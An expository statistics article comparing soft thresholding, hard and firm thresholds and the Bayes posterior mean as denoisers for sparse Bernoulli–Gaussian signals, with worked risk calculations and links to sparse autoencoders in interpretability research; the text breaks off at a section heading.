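# Soft thresholding, hard gates and the Bayes posterior mean as denoisers for sparse Bernoulli–Gaussian signals

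## The problem of estimating one sparse number from a noisy reading

Denoising means estimating a clean value, such as part of a photograph or sound recording, from a measurement with random error. It works best when the clean signal is sparse, with most of its entries at zero and a few of them large. Few signals look sparse in raw form, but many become sparse in the right coordinates. *Statistical Estimation* (Tramel, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) uses wavelets as an example. Wavelets are building blocks that each cover one location at one scale, and a function that is smooth apart from a few jumps has large wavelet coefficients only near the jumps. In the 1990s, the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone turned this into a method that computes each coefficient from the noisy data and sets the small ones to zero.

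Researchers who study the inside of neural networks now face much the same task. They want to know which few of many thousands of possible features are active on a given input, and how strongly, but they have only a vector in which the features are mixed together. In both fields the same problem recurs for each coefficient or feature, so this section starts with a single one.

### The model

Let x be an unknown number and let

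y = x + z

be one reading of it, where the noise z follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The signal x is Bernoulli–Gaussian. With probability 1 − ε it is exactly zero, and with probability ε it takes a value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Statisticians call any such mixture of a point mass at zero and a spread-out distribution a spike-and-slab prior. (Usage varies: Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, give the name Bernoulli–Gaussian to a model in which features are simply on or off and only the noise is Gaussian.)

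The activity rate ε is the probability that the signal is nonzero, and the slab standard deviation s sets the typical size of a nonzero signal relative to the noise. Fixing the noise variance at 1 loses no generality, because dividing every quantity by the noise's standard deviation reduces any other case to this one. The parameter s is therefore effectively a signal-to-noise ratio.

Among 1,000 such numbers with ε = 0.05 and s = 3, about 950 are zero and 50 are active. Noise alone pushes about 43 of the zeros to a reading beyond 2 in size, while only about 26 of the active values give a reading that large. A reading just past two noise standard deviations, which many scientists would treat as a discovery, is therefore more likely to be noise. Some active values are also too small for any method to detect, since about 13 of the 50 are smaller than 1 in size. Lowering ε makes false alarms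 a larger share of the large readings, while raising s reduces both problems.

### Risk, average error and worst-case error

A denoiser is a function f that turns the reading y into an estimate f(y) of x. Its risk at a fixed true value x is the average of (f(y) − x)² over the noise. Three crude denoisers, f(y) = y, f(y) = 0 and f(y) = y/2, show how differently risk can depend on x.

| Denoiser | Risk at x = 0 | Risk at x = 3 | Average error (ε = 0.05, s = 3) | Worst-case error |
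|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(y) = y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f(y) = 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.45 | unbounded |
| f(y) = y/2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.36 | unbounded |

No denoiser has the lowest risk at every x. Tramel and colleagues prove this with a rule that ignores the data and always returns a fixed number ξ. This rule has zero risk when x equals ξ, so a denoiser that was best everywhere would also need zero risk there. Because ξ is arbitrary, that denoiser would have to recover every signal perfectly from noisy data, which is impossible. Comparing denoisers therefore requires a way to reduce each risk curve to one number.

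Average error weights the risk at each x by how often the prior produces that x. In the example, always answering zero gives no error on 95% of signals and an average error of 9 on the rest, for an overall average of 0.45. Halving the reading does a little better. The best linear rule multiplies the reading by about 0.31 and has an average error of about 0.31. Setting small readings to zero and keeping large ones reduces the error to about 0.15, because such a rule can treat a reading of 1 and a reading of 6 differently. Average error depends on the prior, however, and Tramel and colleagues warn that when the prior is unknown, the choice of one can completely skew a comparison between two estimators.

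Worst-case error removes that dependence. It is the largest average error that a denoiser can incur over all signals with activity rate at most ε, whatever the active values are. Always answering zero does badly by this measure, since a signal that equals 1,000 one time in twenty gives it an average error of 50,000. Leaving the reading alone has an error of 1 on every signal. No denoiser has a worst-case error below 1 if x may be any number and there is no limit on how often it is active, but denoisers that exploit a cap on the activity rate can get well below 1. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (2010) connects this setting to the older one of long vectors, with a vector of n entries, k of them non-zero, corresponding to a random number that is non-zero with probability at most ε = k/n.

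### From one number to many

In sparse regression, the data are a vector a that mixes many unknown numbers:

a = Dx + noise.

Here x is a vector of coefficients, most of them zero, and the columns d₁, d₂, … of the matrix D are known directions. Suppose the directions are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and every pair is at right angles. The scalar product of a with d₁ is then y₁ = x₁ + z₁, where z₁ is the noise along d₁, and it doesn't depend on the other coefficients. If the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, z₁, z₂, … are independent, and the regression splits into separate scalar problems, one for each coefficient.

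The LASSO, the standard method for sparse regression, splits in the same way. It chooses the estimate f that minimises ½‖a − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the L1 penalty ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of f. With orthonormal directions, ‖a − Df‖² equals ‖y − f‖² plus a constant that does not depend on f, since rotating a vector does not change its length. When the directions cover only part of the space, the constant is the squared length of the part of a outside their span, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) write out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. The L1 penalty is already a sum over entries, so each fᵢ can be chosen separately to minimise ½(yᵢ − fᵢ)² + λ|fᵢ|, and the solution is soft thresholding.

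Directions are rarely exactly orthogonal, and they cannot all be when they outnumber the dimensions. The scalar problem still arises in some of these cases. For very large random Gaussian matrices, Bayati and Montanari (2010) proved in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* that, at every step of a particular iterative algorithm, the denoiser's inputs behave like the true values plus independent Gaussian noise.

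### Sparse autoencoders

For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A feature might be "this text is in French". Only a few features are active on any one input, and the network can have many more features than the vector has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. In the notation above, the activation vector is a = Dx, but now both D and x are unknown.

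A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find both. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, give its usual form:

- An encoder multiplies a by a weight matrix and adds an offset. The result is one number per feature, the pre-activation.
- An activation function turns the pre-activations into feature values f, most of them zero.
- A linear decoder multiplies the feature values by the learned directions and adds another offset, which gives a reconstruction of a.
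- The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on f that favours sparse codes. The L1 penalty is the classic choice, and some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the activation function takes a noisy number and returns an estimate, so it acts as the denoiser. SAEs are usually wide. Vafaii and colleagues, for example, compared dictionaries of 16,000 to 524,000 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model.

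Speaking of a feature's "true value" involves an assumption, since x is not available during SAE training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably distinguish two features that always occur together. The scalar model assumes the directions are right and measures how well the activation function can then estimate x.

### Interference as noise

The noise in an SAE's readings comes mostly from the other features. Suppose that the encoder reads feature 1 by taking the scalar product of a with a direction d₁ of length 1. Then

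y₁ = x₁ + (d₁·d₂)x₂ + (d₁·d₃)x₃ + …

and everything after x₁ is interference. If d₁ and d₂ have a scalar product of 0.1 and feature 2 is active at 8, feature 1's reading goes up by 0.8 whether or not feature 1 is present. With more directions than dimensions, some of these overlaps must be non-zero.

The scalar model replaces the whole sum with one Gaussian random number because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, roughly independent terms is close to Gaussian. The approximation is plausible when many weakly overlapping features are active, but poor when one or two close neighbours supply most of the sum.

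We can roughly estimate s from the interference between features. Random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/1,000. If 50 other features are active on an input, with independent values of standard deviation s, the interference has variance 50s²/1,000, or s²/20. Rescaling so that this variance is 1 gives s of about 4.5. With 200 features active, s falls to about 2.2. By this estimate, feature values in a fairly dense code are not much larger than the noise, the range where the choice of denoiser matters most. A trained encoder may do better than this, because its weights need not equal the decoder's directions and training can tilt them away from the features that interfere most.

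The smallest example of superposition, two sparse features stored in one dimension, shows the gain from a nonlinear denoiser. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each feature by the share of its variance that a decoder recovers, which is 1 minus the ratio of average error to variance. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A ReLU decoder, which sets negative readings to zero, recovers nearly all of the variance as the features become sparser.

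### Where the analogy is loose

An SAE's loss measures the error in a, while a denoiser's error is about x. If the activation vector is Dx and the SAE has learned the right directions, its reconstruction error is the squared length of D(f − x), and the denoising error summed over features is the squared length of f − x. The two are equal when the directions are orthonormal. For two features with errors e₁ and e₂, the reconstruction error is

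e₁² + e₂² + 2(d₁·d₂)e₁e₂,

and the last term can have either sign.

Suppose that two directions have a scalar product of 0.3, and that feature 1 has the value 5 while feature 2 is off. The readings are 5 and 1.5. A soft threshold of 1 returns 4 and 0.5, so feature 1 comes out too small and feature 2 is a false alarm. The false alarm raises the denoising error from 1 to 1.25 but lowers the reconstruction error from 1 to 0.95, because feature 2 points partly along feature 1 and replaces some of what the threshold removed. Training on reconstruction can therefore reward an error that a denoiser should avoid. If a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, some combinations of errors cancel completely in the reconstruction.

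The analogy works best when each overlap between directions is tiny but the sum over many features is not. With exactly orthonormal directions the two errors agree, but a = Dx has no interference, so there is nothing to denoise. With heavy overlap there is plenty of noise, but the two errors no longer agree. The theory of sparse regression has a condition for the middle case, the restricted isometry property, which Tramel and colleagues describe as being "almost orthogonal" on sparse vectors. It requires that D change the squared length of any vector with at most k non-zero entries by no more than a small fraction δ. If an SAE activates 50 features on an input with 50 true ones, its error f − x can have 100 non-zero entries, so k would have to be at least 100. Random matrices with enough rows satisfy the condition with high probability, but a learned dictionary is not random, and checking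 the condition for a given matrix is computationally intractable.

A smaller mismatch is that a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal is as often negative as positive, while the features of the usual SAEs cannot be negative. Zhu and colleagues show that the common activation functions are soft and hard thresholding restricted to non-negative values, and object that this restriction splits a two-sided concept such as male versus female into two features. For a one-sided feature, the natural choice is to draw the nonzero values from the positive half of the slab. Noise can then cause a false alarm only when it is positive, which halves the risk at x = 0 and favours a somewhat lower threshold. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) treats both the two-sided and the non-negative problem and gives a separate worst-case error for each.

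### Three rules

Soft thresholding, the rule that an L1 penalty implies, sets readings smaller than τ in size to zero and moves all others towards zero by τ. The posterior mean, m(y), is the average of x given the reading y, and when the prior is known no other function of y has a smaller average squared error. Hard gates decide whether a feature is active separately from how large it is. The hard threshold drops readings smaller than θ in size and leaves the rest unchanged, JumpReLU is its one-sided form, and TopK keeps the k largest readings on each input. Hard gates have largely replaced L1 training in SAEs, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a relative of TopK, as the state of the art.

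Gates became popular partly because soft thresholding makes the estimate of every active feature smaller than its reading, a bias known as shrinkage. But the reading is noisy, so the best estimate may well be smaller than the reading too. It is therefore unclear whether SAEs with gates come closer to the optimal denoiser than L1-trained ones do, and whether the shrinkage they remove was an error.

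## The case for soft thresholding: a guarantee that needs only the sparsity level

Given only an upper limit on how often the signal is non-zero, soft thresholding with a suitable threshold keeps the average error below a known bound, whatever the non-zero values are. Its drawback is shrinkage, which made gates popular. Both the guarantee and the shrinkage come from the shape of the L1 penalty.

### From the L1 penalty to the threshold

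For a single reading y, the LASSO picks the x that minimises

F(x) = ½(y − x)² + λ|x|.

The absolute value |x| has slope 1 for positive x, slope −1 for negative x and a corner at zero, which gives three cases.

- If y > λ, the slope of F at positive x is x − y + λ. It reaches zero at x = y − λ.
- If y < −λ, the mirror-image argument gives x = y + λ.
- If y lies between −λ and λ, the slope x + (λ − y) is positive everywhere to the right of zero, and the slope x − (λ + y) is negative everywhere to the left. F rises in both directions, so its minimum is at x = 0.

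With noise variance 1, this is soft thresholding with τ = λ. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the threshold in noise units is λ/σ.

Soft thresholding moves every reading beyond the threshold towards zero by exactly λ, because the penalty's slope is the same at any distance from zero. With y = 3 and λ = 1, moving the estimate x from 3 towards zero lowers the penalty at a rate of 1 and raises the squared-error term at a rate of y − x. The total falls until the gap y − x reaches 1, at x = 2. In the same way, a reading of 300 becomes 299.

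### The risk at one true value

Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. If x = 0, the reading is pure noise z, and the estimate differs from zero only when |z| > τ, where its size is |z| − τ. The risk is therefore

r(0) = 2∫(z − τ)²φ(z)dz, taken from τ to infinity.

Expanding the square gives three integrals, equal to τφ(τ) + Φ(−τ), −2τφ(τ) and τ²Φ(−τ). Their sum yields

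r(0) = 2[(1 + τ²)Φ(−τ) − τφ(τ)].

For other values of x, the error is z − τ if the reading lands above τ, −x if it lands between −τ and τ, and z + τ if it lands below −τ. Only the middle expression depends on x, and neighbouring expressions agree at the boundaries, so the slope of the risk is

r′(x) = 2x · P(|x + z| ≤ τ).

The risk therefore rises steadily as x moves away from zero in either direction. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (2025) states the same property for a wider family of rules that soft-threshold the reading and then divide the result by a constant. When x is very large, nearly every reading exceeds the threshold and the error is z − τ. Its average square is 1 + τ², with 1 from the noise and τ² from the offset.

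| Risk at true value x | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold, τ = 1.14 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.77 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Soft threshold, τ = 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.84 | 4.28 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Unchanged reading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A higher threshold nearly eliminates the error on zeros but raises the error on large values. The risk of soft thresholding remains bounded however large the signal is, whereas the risk of always estimating zero grows without limit.

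### The worst signal and the minimax threshold

A signal with activity rate ε has average error (1 − ε)r(0) plus ε times the average risk over its non-zero values. Because the risk grows with the size of x, an adversary who wants to maximise the error pushes every non-zero value outwards without end. The worst-case error is therefore

(1 − ε) · 2[(1 + τ²)Φ(−τ) − τφ(τ)] + ε(1 + τ²).

No finite signal reaches this value, but moderate active values come close. At ε = 0.1, with the best threshold for that ε, active values of ±3.1 already produce 98% of the worst-case error. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* shows that as ε shrinks, the size of the active values needed to reach any fixed percentage below 100% grows only like √(2 log(1/ε)), where log is the natural logarithm.

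The minimax threshold minimises this worst-case error. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives

2(1 − ε)[φ(τ) − τΦ(−τ)] = ετ.

The quantity 2[φ(τ) − τΦ(−τ)] is the average size of the estimate when the signal is zero, so the left side is the average size of the false alarms. The right side is the average size of the offset on active values far from zero. The minimax threshold makes these two averages equal.

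For ε = 0.1 the solution is τ ≈ 1.14. Active values contribute 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.230 to the error and zeros contribute 0.9 × 0.110 = 0.099, for a total of about 0.329. For ε = 0.01 the solution is τ ≈ 1.95 and the total is about 0.061, of which 0.048 comes from active values.

In the very sparse limit, with one active value per 1/ε readings, the largest of the 1/ε noise values is about √(2 log(1/ε)), and the threshold has to be close to that size to remove them. The offset then adds a squared error of about 2 log(1/ε) to each active value, so the mean squared error approaches 2ε log(1/ε). These formulas are inaccurate at ordinary activity rates.

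| ε | Minimax τ | √(2 log(1/ε)) | Worst-case error | 2ε log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 2.15 | 0.329 | 0.461 |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 2.45 | 0.204 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 3.03 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| 0.000001 | 4.27 | 5.26 | 0.000021 | 0.000028 |

The limiting threshold is 88% too high at ε = 0.1 and 56% too high at ε = 0.01. The limiting error is 40% too high at ε = 0.1 and 50% too high at ε = 0.01. The excess in the error eventually shrinks as ε falls further, but the limiting error is still about a third too high at ε = 10⁻⁶.

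### Choosing a threshold without knowing the sparsity

Donoho and Johnstone also proposed a threshold that does not require knowing the activity rate. The largest of n independent noise values is about √(2 log n), so setting the threshold there removes nearly all pure noise. This universal threshold is 3.72 for 1,000 readings, and in about four out of five batches of that size, no zero entry produces a false alarm. Tramel and colleagues point out that the resulting error is about 2 log n times the error one would get by knowing in advance which entries are non-zero, and that this holds at every sparsity level simultaneously.

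That factor adds a lot of error when the signal is not extremely sparse. If 50 of the 1,000 values are active and far from zero, the universal threshold has an average error of 0.74, more than three times the 0.204 that the minimax threshold achieves. Jiang and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive Threshold Estimation by FDR*, call the universal threshold suboptimal for this reason and set the threshold from the data instead. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, a method for limiting the share of false discoveries when testing many hypotheses. For each k, the rule finds the size that n readings of pure noise would exceed αk times on average, where α is a chosen number below 1. The threshold is the smallest of these sizes that at least k of the actual readings exceed.

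Jiang and Zhang proved that, as n grows and the active fraction shrinks, soft thresholding at this level has nearly the same error as soft thresholding at the best fixed threshold for the true signal. The result holds even when very few values are active. Like the other limiting results, it guarantees little at moderate sizes. In the example with 50 values far from zero among 1,000 and α = 0.1, the rule sets the threshold at about 2.8 and has an error of about 0.44, twice the minimax error.

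### What the advocates claim

The case for soft thresholding is that it bounds the average error using only the sparsity level. If at most 5% of the values are non-zero, setting τ = 1.40 keeps the average error at or below 0.204. This bound holds whatever the slab's standard deviation or shape, including a slab with heavy tails or one with all its mass at a single value.

Soft thresholding is also continuous. A small change in the reading changes the estimate by at most the same amount, whereas a hard threshold at 2 turns a reading of 1.99 into 0 and a reading of 2.01 into 2.01. Such jumps matter in algorithms that threshold repeatedly. *Compressed Sensing Recovery via Nonconvex Shrinkage Penalties* (2015) describes hard thresholding as very unstable inside ADMM, a common method that alternates between fitting the data and applying the threshold. Jiang and Zhang's proof covers only continuous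 rules.

The third argument is about the full regression problem, in which the directions overlap, so the coefficients can no longer be estimated separately. The LASSO objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard algorithms can find it efficiently. Tramel and colleagues focus on soft thresholding because it generalises most easily to problems of this kind. The advantage applies when D is known. A sparse autoencoder has to learn D and x together, and that problem is not convex under either kind of rule.

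Finally, Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2011), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, compared the minimax soft threshold with the best possible rule, allowing any function of the reading. The ratio of the two worst-case errors tends to 1 as ε tends to zero, so in that limit a more complicated function does not improve the worst-case error.

The same paper connects the worst-case error to compressed sensing, which recovers a sparse vector of N entries from n < N random measurements. Approximate message passing, the iterative algorithm that Bayati and Montanari analysed, does this by denoising repeatedly. Donoho and colleagues showed that it succeeds when n/N is greater than the worst-case error of its denoiser and fails when n/N is smaller. At ε = 0.1, soft thresholding therefore needs about 33 measurements per 100 entries, while the best possible rule needs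 about 30. They checked the prediction with 1,000 simulated recoveries at each setting. At ε = 0.05, the success rate of soft thresholding crossed 50% within 0.009 of the predicted ratio for N = 1,000 and within 0.007 for N = 2,000.

### The cost of a constant offset

Soft thresholding shrinks every large reading by the same amount, τ. For a reading far beyond the threshold, this shrinkage serves no purpose, because the reading alone shows that the signal is active. At ε = 0.01, it causes 0.038 of the total worst-case error of 0.061. The ℓ1 penalty behind soft thresholding has the same slope at every size, so it cannot shrink doubtful readings without also shrinking obvious ones.

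In the 1990s, Gao and Bruce proposed firm thresholding as a remedy. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. Readings smaller than τ₁ become zero, readings larger than τ₂ stay as they are, and a straight line joins the two ranges:

f(y) = sign(y) · (|y| − τ₁) · τ₂/(τ₂ − τ₁) for τ₁ < |y| < τ₂.

With τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 3, the firm rule changes a reading of 1.5 to 0.75 and 2.5 to 2.25, and leaves 4 unchanged. It approaches soft thresholding as τ₂ goes to infinity and hard thresholding as τ₂ falls to τ₁. According to *Wavelet methods in statistics* (2007), in small samples the firm rule generally has a smaller mean squared error than either, less bias than soft thresholding and less sensitivity to small changes in the data than hard thresholding.

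Donoho and colleagues computed the smallest worst-case error that each type of rule can achieve when its thresholds suit the activity rate.

| ε | Hard | Soft | Firm | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0729 | 0.0612 | 0.0552 | 0.0533 |
| 0.05 | 0.2676 | 0.2039 | 0.1921 | 0.1841 |
| 0.10 | 0.4497 | 0.3288 | 0.3165 | 0.3025 |
| 0.25 | 0.8141 | 0.5829 | 0.5763 | 0.5516 |

Firm thresholding beats soft thresholding at every rate in the table, though the gain is modest, about 10% at ε = 0.01 and 1% at ε = 0.25. Donoho and colleagues take this as support for the complaint that soft thresholding shrinks large values too much. Hard thresholding removes the offset altogether, which makes the worst case worse.

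Soft thresholding is optimal in the very sparse limit, but at the activity rates in the table its worst-case error is within about 15% of the best possible. The best rule improves on soft thresholding by 5% at ε = 0.25, 8% at ε = 0.1 and 13% at ε = 0.01. The gap widens as the signal gets sparser, so the convergence in the theorem must begin at activity rates below 1%.

Firm thresholding gives up some of the convexity. It also minimises a squared error plus a penalty, but the slope of this penalty starts at τ₁ and falls linearly to zero at x = τ₂, beyond which the penalty stops growing. The penalty curves downwards, but for a single number the sum stays convex as long as τ₂ > τ₁, because the squared error then curves upwards more strongly. *Sparse Regularization via Convex Analysis* (2018) gives the corresponding condition for a reading with an arbitrary scale factor. With more directions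 than dimensions, however, some changes to the coefficients leave Dx unchanged, so the squared error is flat along them and cannot offset the downward curve of a penalty applied to each coefficient separately.

Jiang and Zhang's results extend to firm thresholding. Their method of setting the threshold from the data works for any continuous rule that lies between the soft and hard thresholds and whose slope stays below 2. For the firm rule, τ₂ must be more than twice τ₁. Their theory therefore still holds for a rule that drops the offset on large values, provided the transition is gradual.

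### Signals of limited strength

The worst-case signal has active values much larger than the noise, and real signals are often weaker. If ε = 0.05 and every active value is ±1, the minimax threshold of 1.40 gives an average error of 0.096, almost twice the 0.05 from always estimating zero. If the active values are ±3, the error is 0.196, close to the guaranteed limit of 0.204. The guarantee is nearly tight for strong signals, but for weak ones it does not ensure a smaller error than always estimating zero.

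For a fixed mean square, soft thresholding does worst when all the active values have the same size, because the slope of its risk with respect to x² is P(|x + z| ≤ τ), which falls as |x| grows. The active values of a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal with s = 3 have the same mean square as values of ±3, but their sizes vary, so the average error at this threshold is below 0.196.

Guo, Weng and Maleki (2022), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimaxity and higher-order asymptotics*, added a limit on signal strength to the worst-case analysis. They took the worst case over all signals with activity rate ε whose active values have a mean square of at most μ², in units of the noise variance. As ε goes to zero, the best rule depends on how μ compares with √(log(1/ε)).

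- When μ goes to zero, the best rule is linear: multiply every reading by εμ²/(1 + εμ²). It improves on always answering zero by about ε²μ⁴, and soft thresholding by far less. A rule that never returns an exact zero is therefore the better choice for a very sparse but weak signal.
- When μ grows more slowly than √(log(1/ε)), a combination comes close to the best possible. It soft-thresholds the reading and then multiplies the result by a constant below 1, so it shrinks more than soft thresholding alone.
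- When μ grows faster than √(log(1/ε)), hard thresholding is best. Soft thresholding has the same leading error, 2ε log(1/ε), but a worse next term.

The same order appeared in simulations with 500 and 5,000 readings. Hard thresholding had the smallest error at low noise, soft thresholding followed by linear shrinkage at intermediate noise, and the linear rule at high noise. Guo and colleagues tuned each rule to minimise the actual error, which requires knowing the true signal, so these results show the best each rule can achieve rather than what a user would get.

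Soft thresholding alone is not the best choice in any of the three cases, but these results are limits as ε goes to zero, far from ordinary activity rates. In the strong-signal case, hard thresholding does better in the limit, but Donoho and colleagues computed that its worst-case error at ε = 0.01 is 19% above that of soft thresholding. At ε = 0.05, √(log(1/ε)) is 1.7, and s = 3 is neither clearly above nor clearly below it.

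All of these refinements use more information about the signal, and the advocates accept that this leads to the posterior mean. The best possible rule in the comparison by Donoho and colleagues is a posterior mean, computed for the sparse prior that makes the problem hardest. Montanari and Venkataramanan (2019), in *Estimation of Low-Rank Matrices via Approximate Message Passing*, apply a denoiser at every step of an algorithm that recovers a structured matrix from noise. They use soft thresholding when they know only that the entries are sparse, and the posterior mean when they know how the entries are distributed.

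## The case for the posterior mean: the smallest average error when the prior is known

The minimax threshold uses one fact about the signal, its activity rate. Someone who also knows how the non-zero values are distributed can get a smaller average error with the posterior mean m(y).

### Why no other rule does better on average

Fix a reading y and let a be any estimate. Write x − a as (x − m(y)) + (m(y) − a), square it, and average over x given y. The cross term vanishes because x − m(y) averages to zero, which leaves

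average of (x − a)² given y = v(y) + (m(y) − a)²,

where v(y) is the variance of x given the reading. The choice of a affects only the last term, and that term is zero when a = m(y). Since this holds at every reading, it also holds on average over readings.

By the same formula, the average error of any other denoiser f exceeds the minimum by the average of (f(y) − m(y))². This minimum, the MMSE, is the average of v(y).

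The proof works for a prior of any shape, but the averages must use the distribution that produced the signal. Barbier (2015), in *Statistical Physics and Approximate Message Passing Algorithms for Sparse Linear Estimation Problems*, calls this the prior matching condition. A posterior mean computed from the wrong prior is not guaranteed to have the smallest average error.

The proof also depends on squared error. With absolute error, the best estimate is the median of x given y. If all wrong answers count equally, however small the error, the best estimate is the most probable value. This last criterion is useless for a sparse signal because the best estimate is always zero. After any reading, x has a positive probability of being exactly zero, while every other exact value has probability zero.

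### The formula for a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal

A reading can arise in two ways. If the signal is zero, the reading is pure noise, with density φ(y). If the signal is active, the reading is the sum of two independent normal numbers and has variance 1 + s². Call its density g(y). Bayes' rule gives the activity probability

w(y) = εg(y) / ((1 − ε)φ(y) + εg(y)).

Dividing the top and bottom by εg(y) and writing out the two normal densities turns this into

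w(y) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε) · √(1 + s²) · exp(−c·y²/2)), with c = s²/(1 + s²).

Given that the signal is active, both the prior and the noise are normal, and the average of x is c·y. Given that it is inactive, x is zero. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

m(y) = c · w(y) · y.

Johnstone and Silverman (2004), in *Needles and Straw in Haystacks*, write the posterior mean for any slab as the same kind of product, the activity probability times the average of x given that it is active. The slab's shape changes the second factor, and it affects the activity probability only through g.

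For ε = 0.1 and s = 4, the parts of the formula work as follows.

- The ratio (1 − ε)/ε is the odds against activity before the reading, here 9 to 1.
- The factor √(1 + s²), about 4.1, reflects how thinly active readings spread out. A reading of exactly zero is 4.1 times as likely under pure noise, so it raises the odds against activity to 37 to 1.
- The exponential lowers those odds as the reading grows. At 1.74 they are back at 9 to 1, and any larger reading makes activity more probable than it was at the start.
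- The constant c, here 16/17 or about 0.94, corrects for noise in the size of an active signal. It applies even when activity is certain.

| Reading y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity probability w(y) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Posterior mean m(y) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 4.70 | 9.41 |
| Soft threshold, τ = 1.14 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.86 | 2.86 | 3.86 | 8.86 |

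The soft threshold in the last row is the minimax one for this activity rate. It nearly agrees with the posterior mean at a reading of 3. At 2, it returns three times as much as the posterior mean, although 85% of such readings are noise. At 4, it returns 0.83 less, although 98% of such readings come from active signals. The posterior mean shrinks doubtful readings heavily and clear ones lightly, whereas the soft threshold shrinks every reading beyond the threshold by the same amount.

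The activity probability reaches one half near y = 2.77. This midpoint is not very sensitive to ε, which enters only through a logarithm. Halving ε to 0.05 moves the midpoint to 3.04, and doubling ε to 0.2 moves it to 2.44. Changing s has even less effect, with the midpoint at 2.74 for s = 2 and 2.95 for s = 8. A moderate error in either parameter therefore changes m(y) mainly for readings between about 2 and 4.

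### The shape of the curve

The posterior mean is smooth. Its slope is

c·w(y) + c²y²·w(y)(1 − w(y)),

which is also v(y), the variance of x given the reading. In the example the slope peaks at about 2.4 near a reading of 3, so a small change in the reading there produces a change more than twice as large in the estimate. Soft thresholding never amplifies a change, and hard thresholding has a jump. The slope is also too steep for Jiang and Zhang's theorem about thresholds set from the data, which requires a slope below 2.

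Under Gaussian noise, the slope of the posterior mean is proportional to the signal's posterior variance, which is positive at every y unless the signal always takes the same value. The posterior mean therefore increases everywhere and is zero only at y = 0. It also increases everywhere under any other prior that lets the signal vary, so no such prior gives a posterior mean that is flat around zero, as soft and hard thresholding are.

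As Barbier notes, the LASSO solution, which uses an L1 penalty, is the most probable value under a Laplace prior, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, but the mean under the same prior is not sparse. The zeros therefore come from taking the peak of the posterior rather than from the prior itself. With a penalty weight of 1, a reading of 1 gives a most probable value of 0 and a mean of 0.50, while a reading of 3 gives 2 and 2.03.

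For an SAE, this property rules out the posterior mean as an activation function on its own. Every feature would have a non-zero value on every input, and L0 would equal the number of features in the dictionary. Most of those values would be tiny, like the estimate of 0.014 for a reading of 0.5 in the example.

The posterior mean scales large readings by c, however far they are from zero. In the example, this shrinks a reading y by y/17, which is 0.59 at y = 10. The shrinkage exceeds the soft threshold's offset of 1.14 only when y is above 19.4, nearly five standard deviations from zero for an active signal.

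### Tweedie's formula

The posterior mean has a second form that does not contain the prior. Let p(y) be the density of all readings, from active and inactive signals together. It is the average of φ(y − x) over the prior. The slope of φ(y − x) with respect to y is (x − y)φ(y − x), so the slope of p(y) is p(y) times the average of x − y given the reading, or p(y)(m(y) − y). Dividing by p(y) gives

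m(y) = y + the slope of log p(y).

Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula. In the example, the log density falls at a rate of 1.72 at y = 2, so m(2) = 2 − 1.72 = 0.28. At y = 4 it falls at a rate of only 0.31, so m(4) = 3.69. The correction is large where most readings are pure noise, because the log density drops steeply there. Further out, most readings come from the wide slab, so the log density flattens and the correction is small.

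The formula lets us learn the best denoiser from noisy readings alone, without observing the signals. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes a use in genetics. Studies that measure the effects of very many genetic variants at once tend to overestimate the largest effects, because a variant is more likely to rank near the top if error has inflated its estimate. Following the statistician Bradley Efron, Ferguson and colleagues divide the range of the standardised effects into bins of equal width, estimate the log density from the bins, and add its slope to each effect. The correction for each variant therefore uses the readings of all the others.

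The formula needs Gaussian noise of known variance. If the variance is σ², the slope is multiplied by σ². The formula also needs a good estimate of the slope, which is hard to get where readings are scarce. Among 1,000 readings with ε = 0.1 and s = 4, only about five exceed 8 in size, too few to show how steeply the density falls there. Johnstone and Silverman similarly criticize an earlier method that estimates the density of readings without assuming a particular family of priors. They call it complex to implement and doubt that its theoretical precision would show in samples of moderate size. They prefer to assume a form for the prior and estimate its few parameters.

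### Estimating ε and s from the readings

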